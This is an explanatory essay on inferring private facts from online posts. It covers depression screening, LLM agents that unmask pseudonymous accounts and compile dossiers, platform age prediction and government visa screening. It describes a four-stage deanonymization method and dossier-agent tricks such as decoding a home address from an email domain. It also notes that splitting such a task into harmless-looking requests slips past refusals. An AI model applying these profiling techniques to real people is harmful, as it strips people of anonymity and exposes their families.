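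The example also assumes a more accurate model than the Facebook model for depression. A model that finds 80% of cases with a 10% false-alarm rate would normally have an AUC of at least 0.85, and the Facebook model had 0.69. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without depression, a common simplification, it would find about 28% of cases at the same false-alarm rate. At 2% prevalence, it would correctly flag 56 out of 10,000 people and wrongly flag 980, so only about 5% of the flags would be right.

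More evidence can quickly raise the odds that a user has the condition. Before any flag, the odds are 2 to 98. The model in the first example flags ill people eight times as often as healthy ones (80% against 10%), so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 98, which is the 14% above. A second flag of the same quality would raise them to 128 to 98, or 57%, but only if it rests on separate evidence. A request for low-FODMAP recipes and a complaint about stomach cramps two years later might count as separate evidence. Ten gloomy posts from the week after a funeral would not, because they all have the same cause.

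### Early help and its price

One argument for using posts to detect depression is that many people who need treatment don't get it. Stanford HAI's *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media*, a policy brief by one of the researchers behind the Facebook study, estimates that more than 30 million people in the United States may need mental healthcare but not receive it. Eichstaedt and colleagues cite estimates that only 13% to 49% of people with depression get even minimally adequate treatment. Part of the reason is that a doctor may have only 15 minutes to address all of a patient's health problems.

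In that setting, a precision of 14% may be acceptable. If the 1,140 flagged users have agreed to the screening and the flag leads only to a private offer of a questionnaire, 980 people lose a few minutes and 160 get a chance of earlier help. Eichstaedt says in Medical Xpress that his tool raises "yellow flags", and he hopes it could eventually send the people it identifies directly to treatments that can reach large numbers. But finding people doesn't get them treated, which weakens the case for screening. If a health service already has a waiting list, screening would mainly make it longer.

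The same list causes a different kind of harm if an insurer or employer has it. The 160 people the model correctly flagged lose control over who knows about their illness, and may face stigma or lose a job because of it. The other 980 can face the same treatment for an illness they don't have, and they can't correct the mistake if nobody tells them they were flagged. Merchant and colleagues mention that companies have already tested using social media risk profiles to price car insurance.

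Low precision doesn't necessarily discourage this. An insurer that turns away all 1,140 people avoids a group with seven times the usual rate of illness, and the people it rejected are the ones harmed by the 980 errors. A clinic has a reason to care about false alarms, because it has to see the patients.

The biggest difference between the two uses is consent. All the patients in the medical-record studies had agreed to share their data, while people whose public posts are run through a model have not agreed to that. Eichstaedt and colleagues warn that people may change what they write once they know who might analyze it. Members of support forums have the most to lose, because they could stop describing their symptoms to the people most likely to understand them.

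## From a profile to a name, and from a name to a dossier

An insurer can't turn away "a woman of about 47 in Melbourne with depression" unless it knows who she is. The same inference can be nearly harmless while her account stays pseudonymous, but she could lose a job over it once someone finds out who owns the account. Someone who knows her name can also find material she didn't write, such as a university newsletter or her sister's wedding photos.

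The work of connecting a profile to a name used to be enough to protect most people. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, meaning that the facts are public but collecting them costs more than anyone would spend on an ordinary person. Experiments published in 2026 put a price on finding the owner of an account and on investigating someone whose name is known.

### How a few facts single someone out

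*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a ZIP code, date of birth and sex are enough to identify 87% of the US population. A rough calculation shows why. A ZIP code area has about 10,000 residents. There are about 29,200 possible dates of birth in 80 years, which makes 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If each resident is equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 84% of them share theirs with nobody else in the area.

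Posts seldom reveal a full date of birth. Suppose a model infers only the writer's ZIP code, sex and five-year age band. Sex and age band divide the ZIP code's residents into just 32 groups of about 310 people each. If one in 50 people in the writer's group is a nurse, and one in three of those nurses is divorced (both shares are invented), then knowing the writer's job narrows the group to about six people, and knowing that the writer is divorced narrows it to two. None of these facts is secret, and a colleague would recognize the writer from them.

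If each of the five inferences has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five are right only 44% of the time. Someone who rules out every candidate who doesn't match all five will therefore rule out the right person more often than not. Choosing the candidate who fits best overall works better, and language models can now make that judgment cheaply.

A list of candidates also helps. Chen and colleagues give the example of a student who posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and calls it their "first paper". Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city the user is posting from, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so an agent can look up the first author from that university. That author may not be the student, because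 a person's first paper isn't necessarily one on which they are the first author. But even if the agent has to consider every author from that university, only a handful of names may be left.

### An agent that named 226 people

Du and colleagues, who built AutoProfiler, had searched LinkedIn by hand to see whom a profile might belong to. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues gave the whole job to an agent with web search. To have identities they could check, they chose 338 people whose profiles on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed the names, handles and web addresses that would have given away the answer. It kept employers, universities, interests and the names of people the user knew.

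The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in nearly all the other cases, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, it identified 25% to 52%, with a precision of 72% to 90%.

The 67% is a poor estimate of the risk to someone trying to stay hidden. People who link an account to LinkedIn don't much mind being found, so they have probably also written freely about their employer and city. Removing the link leaves those details in place. Lermen and colleagues say that these accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They expect precision to fall less than recall on harder accounts, because a cautious agent that finds too little evidence should decline to answer instead of naming the wrong person.

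One small test involved people who hadn't revealed their identities. Anthropic had released partly redacted transcripts of its AI's interviews with 125 scientists, and an earlier researcher, Li, had identified six of them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who described their past research. It produced names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of these to be right, though they couldn't verify this. Those nine are 27% of the group, well below the 67% on Hacker News. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because the work they describe tends to appear in papers under their names.

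### Searching 89,000 accounts in four stages

A stalker or an employer often knows the name already and wants to find the hidden account. For this, Lermen and colleagues built a method with four stages, which can compare one person with a very large number of accounts:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each account's posts into a short profile covering things like work, interests and details the writer let slip.
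2. **Search.** A program converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then shortlists the accounts whose numbers are closest to those of the known person.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted accounts and picks the best match or none. A more capable model then checks that choice.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker ignores those below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer wrong matches but also fewer people found.

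They tested this by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, they adapted a well-known method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public accounts on IMDb, a film website. The table shows how many people each method found at two levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
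|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes, while the classical method found one person. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage a little, because the classical method was designed for film ratings and here used 332 fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages. The gain from adding the reasoning stage, from 4.4% to 45.1%, is more informative because both versions used the same profiles.

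The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it looks, however, because when only four or five mistakes are allowed, one extra confident mistake can move the threshold a long way. In a separate test of how the number of candidates affects the result, recall for the method with reasoning was only 33.0% at the same precision and with the same 89,000 candidates. The figures at 90% precision are steadier. At that level, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, so adding many more accounts protects people surprisingly little.

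The models may also have seen some of these accounts and their links during training. Lermen and colleagues note that more reasoning improved the results, which memorized links alone wouldn't explain, but they can't rule out that memorization helped.

The models matched a far smaller share of users when they had only opinions about films to work with. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had written both in r/movies and in a smaller film community, and treated the two halves of each person's activity as separate accounts. They reduced the posts to film titles, estimated ratings, dates and remarks. At 99% precision, the method matched 2.8% of the users, or about 270 people. Nearly half of the users had only one film in common between their two halves, which left very little evidence for a match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for those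 with ten or more.

A third test more closely resembles the case of someone who abandons an account after a divorce and opens another. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, left out the year in between, and added the later comments of 5,000 other people as false candidates. The method still matched a third of the users at 99% precision. A new username gives limited protection to someone who keeps the same hobbies, job and home town.

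### When there is no account to find

In all these tests with four stages, the person's other account was among the candidates. An employer checking job applicants wouldn't know whether they had a hidden account at all, and this creates the same base-rate problem as with diagnoses. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have an account to find. For these people, T is how often the method picks the right account, and M is how often it picks a wrong one. F is how often it picks an account for someone who has none. In an invented example, T is 45%, and M and F are both 0.5%.

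| Share of people with an account to find | Matches that are right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 47% |

Lermen and colleagues calculate from the Reddit data that a version of their method would still find 9% of the people who have an account, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. This is hard to believe, because F would have to be about one in a million for that precision, and their test included only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the method had falsely matched none of them, F could be as high as six in 10,000, and fewer than 2% of the matches would then be right. The researchers warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

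An employer screening thousands of applicants could therefore find many "hidden accounts" that belong to somebody else. An ex-husband who already knows that his former wife posts on a particular forum doesn't have this problem.

### From a name to a dossier

Starting from a name makes the search easier because the name leads to the sources. In *Profiling for Pennies*, from May 2026, Chen and colleagues imagine a stranger who knows only a person's full name and employer or university. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, collects information about that person from the web, filters out irrelevant pages and reconciles contradictory ones. They report that over 90% of the facts it produced were accurate, and that each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The 90% figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how much the agent missed.

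They sort the results into three tiers by how much work it takes to find them. An email address is in the first tier because a keyword search can find it. The second tier contains facts that a reader has to infer from one source, and the third contains conclusions that require several unrelated sources.

The agent in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), described on 1 December, starts with a name and enough detail to tell the person apart from others with the same name. It then writes a dossier on that person using only sources that anyone can query online. According to a Russian security news article, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), these sources include social networks, public registers and commercial databases, among them services that search old data leaks.

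Antipov reports that the researchers gave the agent and three private investigators 88 intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of seven consenting volunteers. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. They spent about four hours and $284 on each investigation and got 55% of the answers right. The agent reached the same score for $16, about one eighteenth of the cost, and 78% when its average budget rose to $70. It answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

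Seven people is a very small sample, even with a dozen questions about each, because one volunteer with an unusually public life can raise the score on all the questions about them. The investigators also couldn't do some of their usual work during the test, such as interviewing witnesses and visiting places. The test is good evidence that the agent can compete with a professional working at a desk, but an investigator who can talk to the neighbours may still learn things that aren't online.

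In the main experiment, which was larger, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, of whom 89 read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. The average dossier contained about 12,800 words and 12 photos, and cost about $100. Antipov reports that the volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Paleka and colleagues write that the volunteers' median estimate of the time a person would have needed to produce a dossier was 30 hours. At $72 an hour, that would cost $2,160, though few of the volunteers probably knew how long such work takes.

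These ratings have an advantage over most attribute-inference scores because the volunteers know whether they are married and where they live. The volunteers are less reliable judges of what the dossiers said about other people, such as a grandparent or an ex-partner.

### Affairs, fathers and home addresses

Some of the most uncomfortable findings concerned family and relationships. In one dossier, the agent dated a volunteer's relationship with an ex-partner to 2017–2019 and noted that the relationship with the current partner might go back to 2017. The volunteer confirmed that the overlap "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Neither relationship was a secret, and the affair became visible only when someone compared the dates. A wrong date or an open relationship could have produced the same overlap, and a reader other than the volunteer couldn't tell which explanation was right.

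Another volunteer was surprised to see their father named, because neither of them had publicly mentioned being related. Antipov describes the relative as a senior military officer. A third dossier described how the volunteer's father had vanished from the family home, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. A fourth mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, so an agent investigating one person may also expose another person's health information.

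The agent found one home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere on the internet. The family's email domain contained an abbreviation of the street and house number, which the agent deciphered. It also guessed the URLs of unlisted parts of websites and inferred time zones from Git commits, which are time-stamped records of changes to code. A series of commits can show when someone was abroad.

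About 80% of the volunteers came across at least one surprising finding, with a median of 11 per person, but the two press accounts disagree about what the volunteers were asked. Antipov describes these findings as facts that volunteers thought extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese technology article, describes them as facts that shocked people. An old address can be hard to find without shocking anyone, so the figure doesn't show that four in five people have a secret online. The share who thought their dossier could seriously harm them or people close to them, 27%, is a better measure of the danger.

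### Errors, decoys and refusals

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier, according to both press accounts. Antipov adds that a detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the statements to be false and could not settle another 2%. These results are consistent. If 3% of statements are false, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one error, and a text of 12,800 words probably makes many more statements than that.

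Some of the agent's mistakes were funny, such as taking a family cat's Facebook account to be that of a volunteer's sister. Others could do real damage. The agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. If 3% of the statements in a 500-statement dossier were false, that would be 15 false statements, about two of which could cause serious harm.

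An employer who reads a mostly accurate dossier can't tell which details are false. A correct address and job history make a false accusation more believable, and the applicant may never get to see the dossier. An unusually accurate dossier could therefore harm a person more than an obviously sloppy one with the same false accusation.

The researchers also tried planting false information about one volunteer. They put an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent cross-checked these details against other sources and noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring information. Only the false acknowledgement had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more on checking.

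One volunteer with a few mild decoys is too little evidence to tell whether decoys work. These were easy to catch because they contradicted years of older, accurate information. A false home town would be much harder to detect if the person had used it since their first post and their friends repeated it. But few people plan that far ahead, and an agent that notices clumsy decoys may draw a reader's attention to what the person wanted to hide.

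42% of the volunteers in 爱范儿's account thought AI assistants should usually refuse to do this kind of profiling, and 14% thought they should usually help. The other 44% took neither position, even though they had just read their own dossiers. Some may have seen good uses for profiling. Chen and colleagues, for example, intend IcebergExplorer to let people check their own exposure. The researchers behind the dossiers haven't published their agent, and they want AI companies to test models for this ability before release, as companies do for hacking.

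Refusals would probably stop the crudest requests, such as asking a chatbot to find out everything about a named neighbour. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about stopping more, because their four stages consist of summarizing, searching and ranking, and each request looks harmless on its own. The models declined to summarize 83 users in the Reddit test because the comments contained inappropriate content, not because the request threatened the users' anonymity.

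### People who wrote nothing

Deleting one's own posts doesn't help much if other people supply the facts. Suppose a woman writes "Happy 40th to my little brother!" on 3 May 2019 and tags him. He was therefore born on 3 May 1979 and is 47 in December 2026. From his own posts, a model might only have narrowed his age to a five-year band. His sister has published his exact date of birth, the detail that made Sweeney's combination so powerful. She has also revealed that he has an older sister, and her profile may name their parents.

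Researchers knew about this years before ChatGPT. In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017) ignored what social media users wrote and looked only at the public comments that others addressed to them. From these comments, classifiers could infer a user's gender, age, religion, diet and personality traits. The comments were more revealing than the user's own writing. For example, friends' jokes about a person's age can reveal it even if that person avoids mentioning it.

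Chen and colleagues note that universities, employers and community groups also publish personal information, such as lists of scholarship winners, to promote themselves or keep a record. These organizations seldom see this as a privacy problem because each item is harmless on its own, and they have little reason to take it down years later. Even a successful removal request may come too late. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI search tools kept displaying a profile, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

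Personal assistants and apps add private sources to the public ones. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) notes that the system Radway and colleagues tested on smartphone data could often make accurate and invasive inferences about people in a participant's social circle too. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse Is Building Dossiers on Your Friends and Family* (2026) reports, citing internal files, that Meta's assistant Muse builds detailed profiles of its users' contacts, including people who have never used it.

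This also limits whom a volunteer's consent can cover. The volunteers in the dossier experiment had agreed to be investigated, and an ethics review had approved the study. But the agent could hardly describe their families and relationships without investigating their parents, siblings and partners, and a volunteer can't consent for an ex-partner or a relative in a psychiatric institution.

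## Platforms that estimate their users' ages

Social media and chatbot companies openly infer whether a user is a minor. They can't rely on the date of birth entered at sign-up, because a child can enter a false one. They have better evidence than a stranger reading public posts, such as login times and what each person watches, but they need a more precise answer. The Reddit experiment accepted guesses within five years of the true age, so guessing that a 16-year-old was 21 would have counted as correct.

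In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, Ortutay (2026) distinguishes age estimation from true age verification, because AI can often estimate a person's age accurately but can't confirm a birth date. Google began estimating YouTube users' ages from their watch histories in 2025. OpenAI and Meta have described their systems in more detail.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI set out its plans in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. It began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. Most of these signals are about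 behaviour rather than text.

If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version it introduced in August 2026. The teen version limits content such as graphic violence, romantic and sexual roleplay, and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. The user keeps the account and sees no ads. Predictions can change, so OpenAI can move someone who has used the adult version for months.

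An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. People who dislike having their age inferred can therefore stop it by giving Persona a selfie or ID, which reveals far more than their age. They can also object by email.

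The model also classifies some minors as adults. They can verify their age to keep the teen protections, though I doubt many will, and their parents can't do it for them.

OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, with adults stuck in teen mode who worry that getting out would compromise their privacy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there are. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so about 900 million of them are adults, and misclassifying 1% of those adults would affect nine million people.

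The best outside test comes from *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the American child-safety group Common Sense Media. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and similar subjects. ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its replies.

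Seven days on a few new accounts can't establish an error rate, and the system may need a longer history before it reacts. The failure to act on "I'm 13" is harder to excuse, because it states the user's age directly. Perhaps the age model receives only a summary of topics, while the chatbot receives the actual words. OpenAI may also have decided not to trust a single statement, since a parent or teacher might write "I'm 13, explain fractions to me" to get a simpler answer. But the testers said it repeatedly, and OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

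### Birthday messages and school grades on Instagram

In 2021, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, was already estimating users' ages from "Happy Birthday" posts, according to a company statement quoted by 9to5Mac. Such a post, like the one from the sister who wished her brother a happy 40th, can reveal a user's age even if their profile lists a different one.

Meta (2022) described its "adult classifier", which separates adults from 13- to 17-year-olds. The company trained it on profile information, such as when someone opened the account, and on interactions with other profiles and content, because people of the same age tend to interact with similar things. To test it, Meta removed identifying details from posts likely to reveal age, such as birthday posts, and had staff label each author an adult or a teen. It then compared the classifier's predictions with these labels. Meta was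 also testing models that estimate age from writing style.

As in the Reddit experiment, the labels cover only people whose age a reader could judge, so a classifier could score well on them and still do badly on teenagers who never mention a birthday. Meta said it had a method for keeping the test set representative and that it separately checked how the classifier did on new users with little activity, but it published no results.

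Since then, Meta has added more signals. Ortutay lists a person's friends, the posts they linger on and the times they log in, and explains that someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age. A teacher would also be offline then, so this signal is useful only in combination with others.

Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes a separate search for children under 13, who aren't allowed on either platform. AI checks entire profiles, including captions, comments and bios, for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. Such a system has to distinguish "I start third grade tomorrow" from "my daughter starts third grade tomorrow", or it could classify a parent as a child.

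Meta's AI also examines photos and videos. In May 2026 Meta said the AI looked for cues such as height and bone structure, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026). Meta corrected its post on 31 July to say that the AI uses no biometric data, and the post now mentions only "visual cues".

Meta puts users it suspects are teenagers into Teen Accounts, even if they listed an adult birthday. These accounts limit who can contact them and what they see. Meta began doing this in the US in April 2025, added Britain, Canada and Australia that September, and announced in May 2026 that it was expanding to the EU and Brazil. If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user proves their age.

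When testing began, adults Meta mistook for teenagers could change their settings back, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Testing AI That Can Catch Teenagers*. But anyone Meta suspects of changing their birthday to escape the teen settings has to show an ID or take a video selfie, which the company Yoti uses to estimate their age. Meta promises to delete IDs within 30 days.

A face scan can also get a young adult's age wrong, because it is another estimate. The gaming platform Roblox uses face scans too, and its safety chief told reporters that they are accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. A scan with that margin can't reliably tell a 19-year-old from a 17-year-old. Some experts also doubt that face scans are reliable for women and some ethnic groups. Anyone whose age the scan gets wrong needs an ID, and Meta pointed out in 2022 that many people, especially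 young ones, don't have one.

### Where to set the cutoff

A classifier of this kind typically scores how likely each account's owner is to be a minor, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts that list an adult birthday, and 1,000 of them belong to minors. The table shows the results for three cutoffs on a scale from 0 to 100 (all the numbers are invented).

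| Cutoff | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults misjudged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 600 | 400 | 90 | 87% |
| 50 | 880 | 120 | 720 | 55% |
| 30 | 970 | 30 | 2,250 | 30% |

Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 50 catches 280 more minors and misjudges 630 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Lowering it again, to 30, catches only 90 more minors and misjudges another 1,530 adults, or 17 for each extra minor. The minors still missed are those who look most like adults, such as a 17-year-old with a full-time job, so the platform has to flag many adults to find them, and it can reduce both errors at once only with better signals.

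The right cutoff depends on what the platform does to the people it flags. An adult mistakenly placed in ChatGPT for Teens can still use ChatGPT for most purposes, so a low cutoff may be reasonable there. If Meta mistakes an adult for a 12-year-old, that person could lose years of photos and messages, so its cutoff should be much higher.

Companies are also more likely to discover that they misjudged an adult than a minor, because adults have a reason to complain about restrictions, while a 14-year-old with an adult account has good reason to keep quiet. A company that adjusts its cutoff in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too high and miss more minors. Companies could publish the number of successful appeals as a minimum for the number of adults they misjudged, but this would leave out adults who accepted the restrictions rather than send in a selfie.

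### Minimum ages and the Meta settlement

The usual minimum age of 13 comes largely from an American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. For years, companies could mostly comply by asking for a date of birth. *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (Diwanji, 2021) describes how Meta turned away people who entered an age below the minimum and restricted those who kept trying different birth dates.

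Under Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024, major social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps since 10 December 2025 to keep people under 16 from having accounts, and can face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Asking users for their birthday is unlikely to be enough, and the Act forbids platforms to make government ID the only way of proving age, so estimating age is an obvious choice. However, a classifier built to separate adults from teenagers doesn't show whether someone is 15 or 16.

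The strongest pressure on platforms in the United States in late 2026 comes from a lawsuit. In August, Meta settled child-safety claims with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. That month, a New Mexico court also ordered the company to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

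The main settlement limits the error rates of Meta's age-estimation methods, which Meta had never published. Within two years, each method must have a false positive rate of at most 3% for users aged 13 to 15 and 10% for those aged 16 and 17, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2026). A false positive here is a minor whom the system classifies as an adult, whereas in diagnosis it is a healthy person whom the system flags. The looser limit for older teenagers makes sense because they are harder to tell apart from young adults. If the 12% reported for ChatGPT measures the same thing, OpenAI's system would exceed both limits.

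These two limits don't restrict how many adults Meta may mistake for minors. A system that treated every user as a minor would have a false positive rate of zero, so Meta could meet its targets by lowering the cutoff. In the invented example, the cutoff that misses 3% of minors also wrongly classifies a quarter of the adults.

Meta could avoid some of those errors by using facts it already has. EFF speculates that the company might accept as proof of age a Facebook account more than 18 years old, or marriage to a user whose age it has already checked. Using marriage this way would mean inferring a person's age from their family situation. Any such method would still have to meet the accuracy standards.

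ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* adds that the judgment requires an independent auditor, includes a rule on deleting data and imposes obligations for ten years. The states also gave up their child-privacy claims over the data that Meta's under-13 model needs. Detecting children requires analyzing their data before the platform knows who they are, so it can't ask their parents for permission first.

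### The dispute over age checks

Child-safety groups argue that no protection works if the company doesn't know who is a child. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Common Sense Media supports separate versions for minors in principle, and that its lawyer Holly Grosshans welcomed the "robust age assurance" in the Meta settlement. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, concludes from the group's failed attempts to trigger teen mode that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before it gives anyone access.

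Stronger checks are a problem for adults, who have to pass them too. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2026) that the Meta settlement will "subject all users to invasive age assurance". In a blog post that Ortutay quotes, EFF argues that every method makes users hand over sensitive information linking their offline identity to their online activity, and that this information can then be leaked, hacked or misused.

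That objection is strongest against a compulsory ID check. With estimation, most people don't have to provide anything new, and only those the system misjudges have to choose between restrictions and a selfie. I think this makes estimation better than an ID check for something as mild as a teen mode. But it also reduces privacy, because the company analyzes private activity for a purpose the user didn't choose. The same chats that suggest someone's age can also reveal a pregnancy or a divorce, and people who discuss such things under an invented name have the most to lose from attaching their face to the account. Deletion within 7 or 30 days reduces the danger, but users have to trust the company to do it unless an auditor checks.

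Meta wants laws that make app stores, rather than apps like its own, verify each user's age. The stores would check once and pass the result to every app, so people wouldn't have to prove their age to each company separately. Google, which runs one of the two biggest app stores, objects that this wouldn't cover desktop computers or devices that a family shares. If a nine-year-old used a tablet registered to her 40-year-old mother, the app store would still tell apps that the user was an adult. A platform that estimates age from behaviour could in principle detect the child, but only by continuing to monitor them both.

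## Governments and their suppliers screening public posts

The US government has greatly expanded its screening of social media since 2025, partly with tools that their vendors advertise as using AI. Errors in this screening can have more serious consequences than a platform mistaking an adult for a teenager, which the adult can usually fix with a selfie. A student can lose their visa if an immigration officer mistakes them for a supporter of terrorism.

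News reports often don't distinguish between collecting posts and linking them to a person, classifying each post (for example, as negative or as being about Israel), and inferring something about the author. A program might save the post "No more weapons for Israel" and correctly label it "critical of Israel". If it then concludes that the author supports Hamas, it is making an inference for which the post provides hardly any evidence. Most of the public evidence concerns collecting and classifying.

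### Sorting posts for a fraction of a cent

In November 2023, Forbes reported that the surveillance company Social Links was using ChatGPT to judge the sentiment of posts, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Apparently a Great Surveillance Tool*. Gizmodo reports that at a security conference in Paris, the company gave ChatGPT data it had collected with its own tool about a controversy in Spain, and ChatGPT rated the posts positive, negative or neutral. The demonstration showed only this kind of classification. Social Links had more than 500 customers at the time, according to an extract from the Forbes article in beSpacific's *ChatGPT Has Been Turned Into A Social Media Surveillance Assistant*.

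NATO StratCom COE's *Virtual Manipulation Brief* (2023) reports that using GPT-4 to classify 650,000 posts by content, relevance and sentiment towards NATO cost $130. A person who spent ten seconds on each post would need about 1,800 hours. The research was about messaging on NATO in general, but anyone with the same labels could group them by author and get a list of people who seem to dislike NATO.

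ACLU of Florida's *Will ChatGPT Revolutionize Surveillance* suggests that employers could also use a model to flag staff who are looking for a new job, though this use is undocumented. There is much less public evidence of employers, insurers or data brokers using language models for such screening than there is for governments.

### Screening students and immigrants

Axios' *Scoop* (March 2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. It included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. An official said a post could be grounds for revoking a visa if it appeared to endorse the October 2023 attack on Israel and looked "pro-Hamas". The article doesn't make clear whether the AI only searched for such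 posts or also assessed their authors. JNS's *US State Department to vet social media of student visa applicants* later described officials as coy about how they might use AI, though they said consular officers are responsible for the final judgment.

The instructions to those officers are better documented. UAW, CWA and AFT, three labor unions suing the government, quote many of them in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026). In June 2025, the State Department told officers to review the entire online presence of student and exchange visitors who apply for visas, and to identify those with "hostile attitudes" toward American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. To do this, officers have to infer what the author thinks. These applicants also have to make their social media profiles public. The department extended that rule in December 2025 to skilled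 workers applying for H-1B visas and their dependents.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards and citizenship, also screens posts and completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the complaint, USCIS instructed officers in March 2026 guidance to treat a history of supporting anti-American views or antisemitic terrorism as "overwhelmingly negative". One example is a post showing a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced with "Palestine".

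The administration justifies the screening mainly on security grounds. The official quoted by Axios argued that a department serious about national security would be negligent to ignore public information about visa applicants. The legal basis includes two executive orders from January 2025. One makes it US policy to protect citizens from foreigners who plan terrorist attacks, threaten national security or "espouse hateful ideology", and the other concerns antisemitism. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 bars people with certain connections to terrorism and lets the secretary of state revoke visas.

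In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York emphasizes the limits on these powers. The memorandum cites a March 2025 State Department cable, which reminded consular officers that they can't revoke a visa merely because they suspect someone is ineligible. Officers need specific information that points to a particular provision of the Act.

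### What the court has and hasn't decided

The unions sued in October 2025, alleging that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security run a joint program to find and punish opinions the government dislikes, in violation of the First Amendment. The government replies that the unions describe separate activities as one program, when the agencies use different technologies for different purposes. It also disputes that it screens the social media of all 55 million visa holders.

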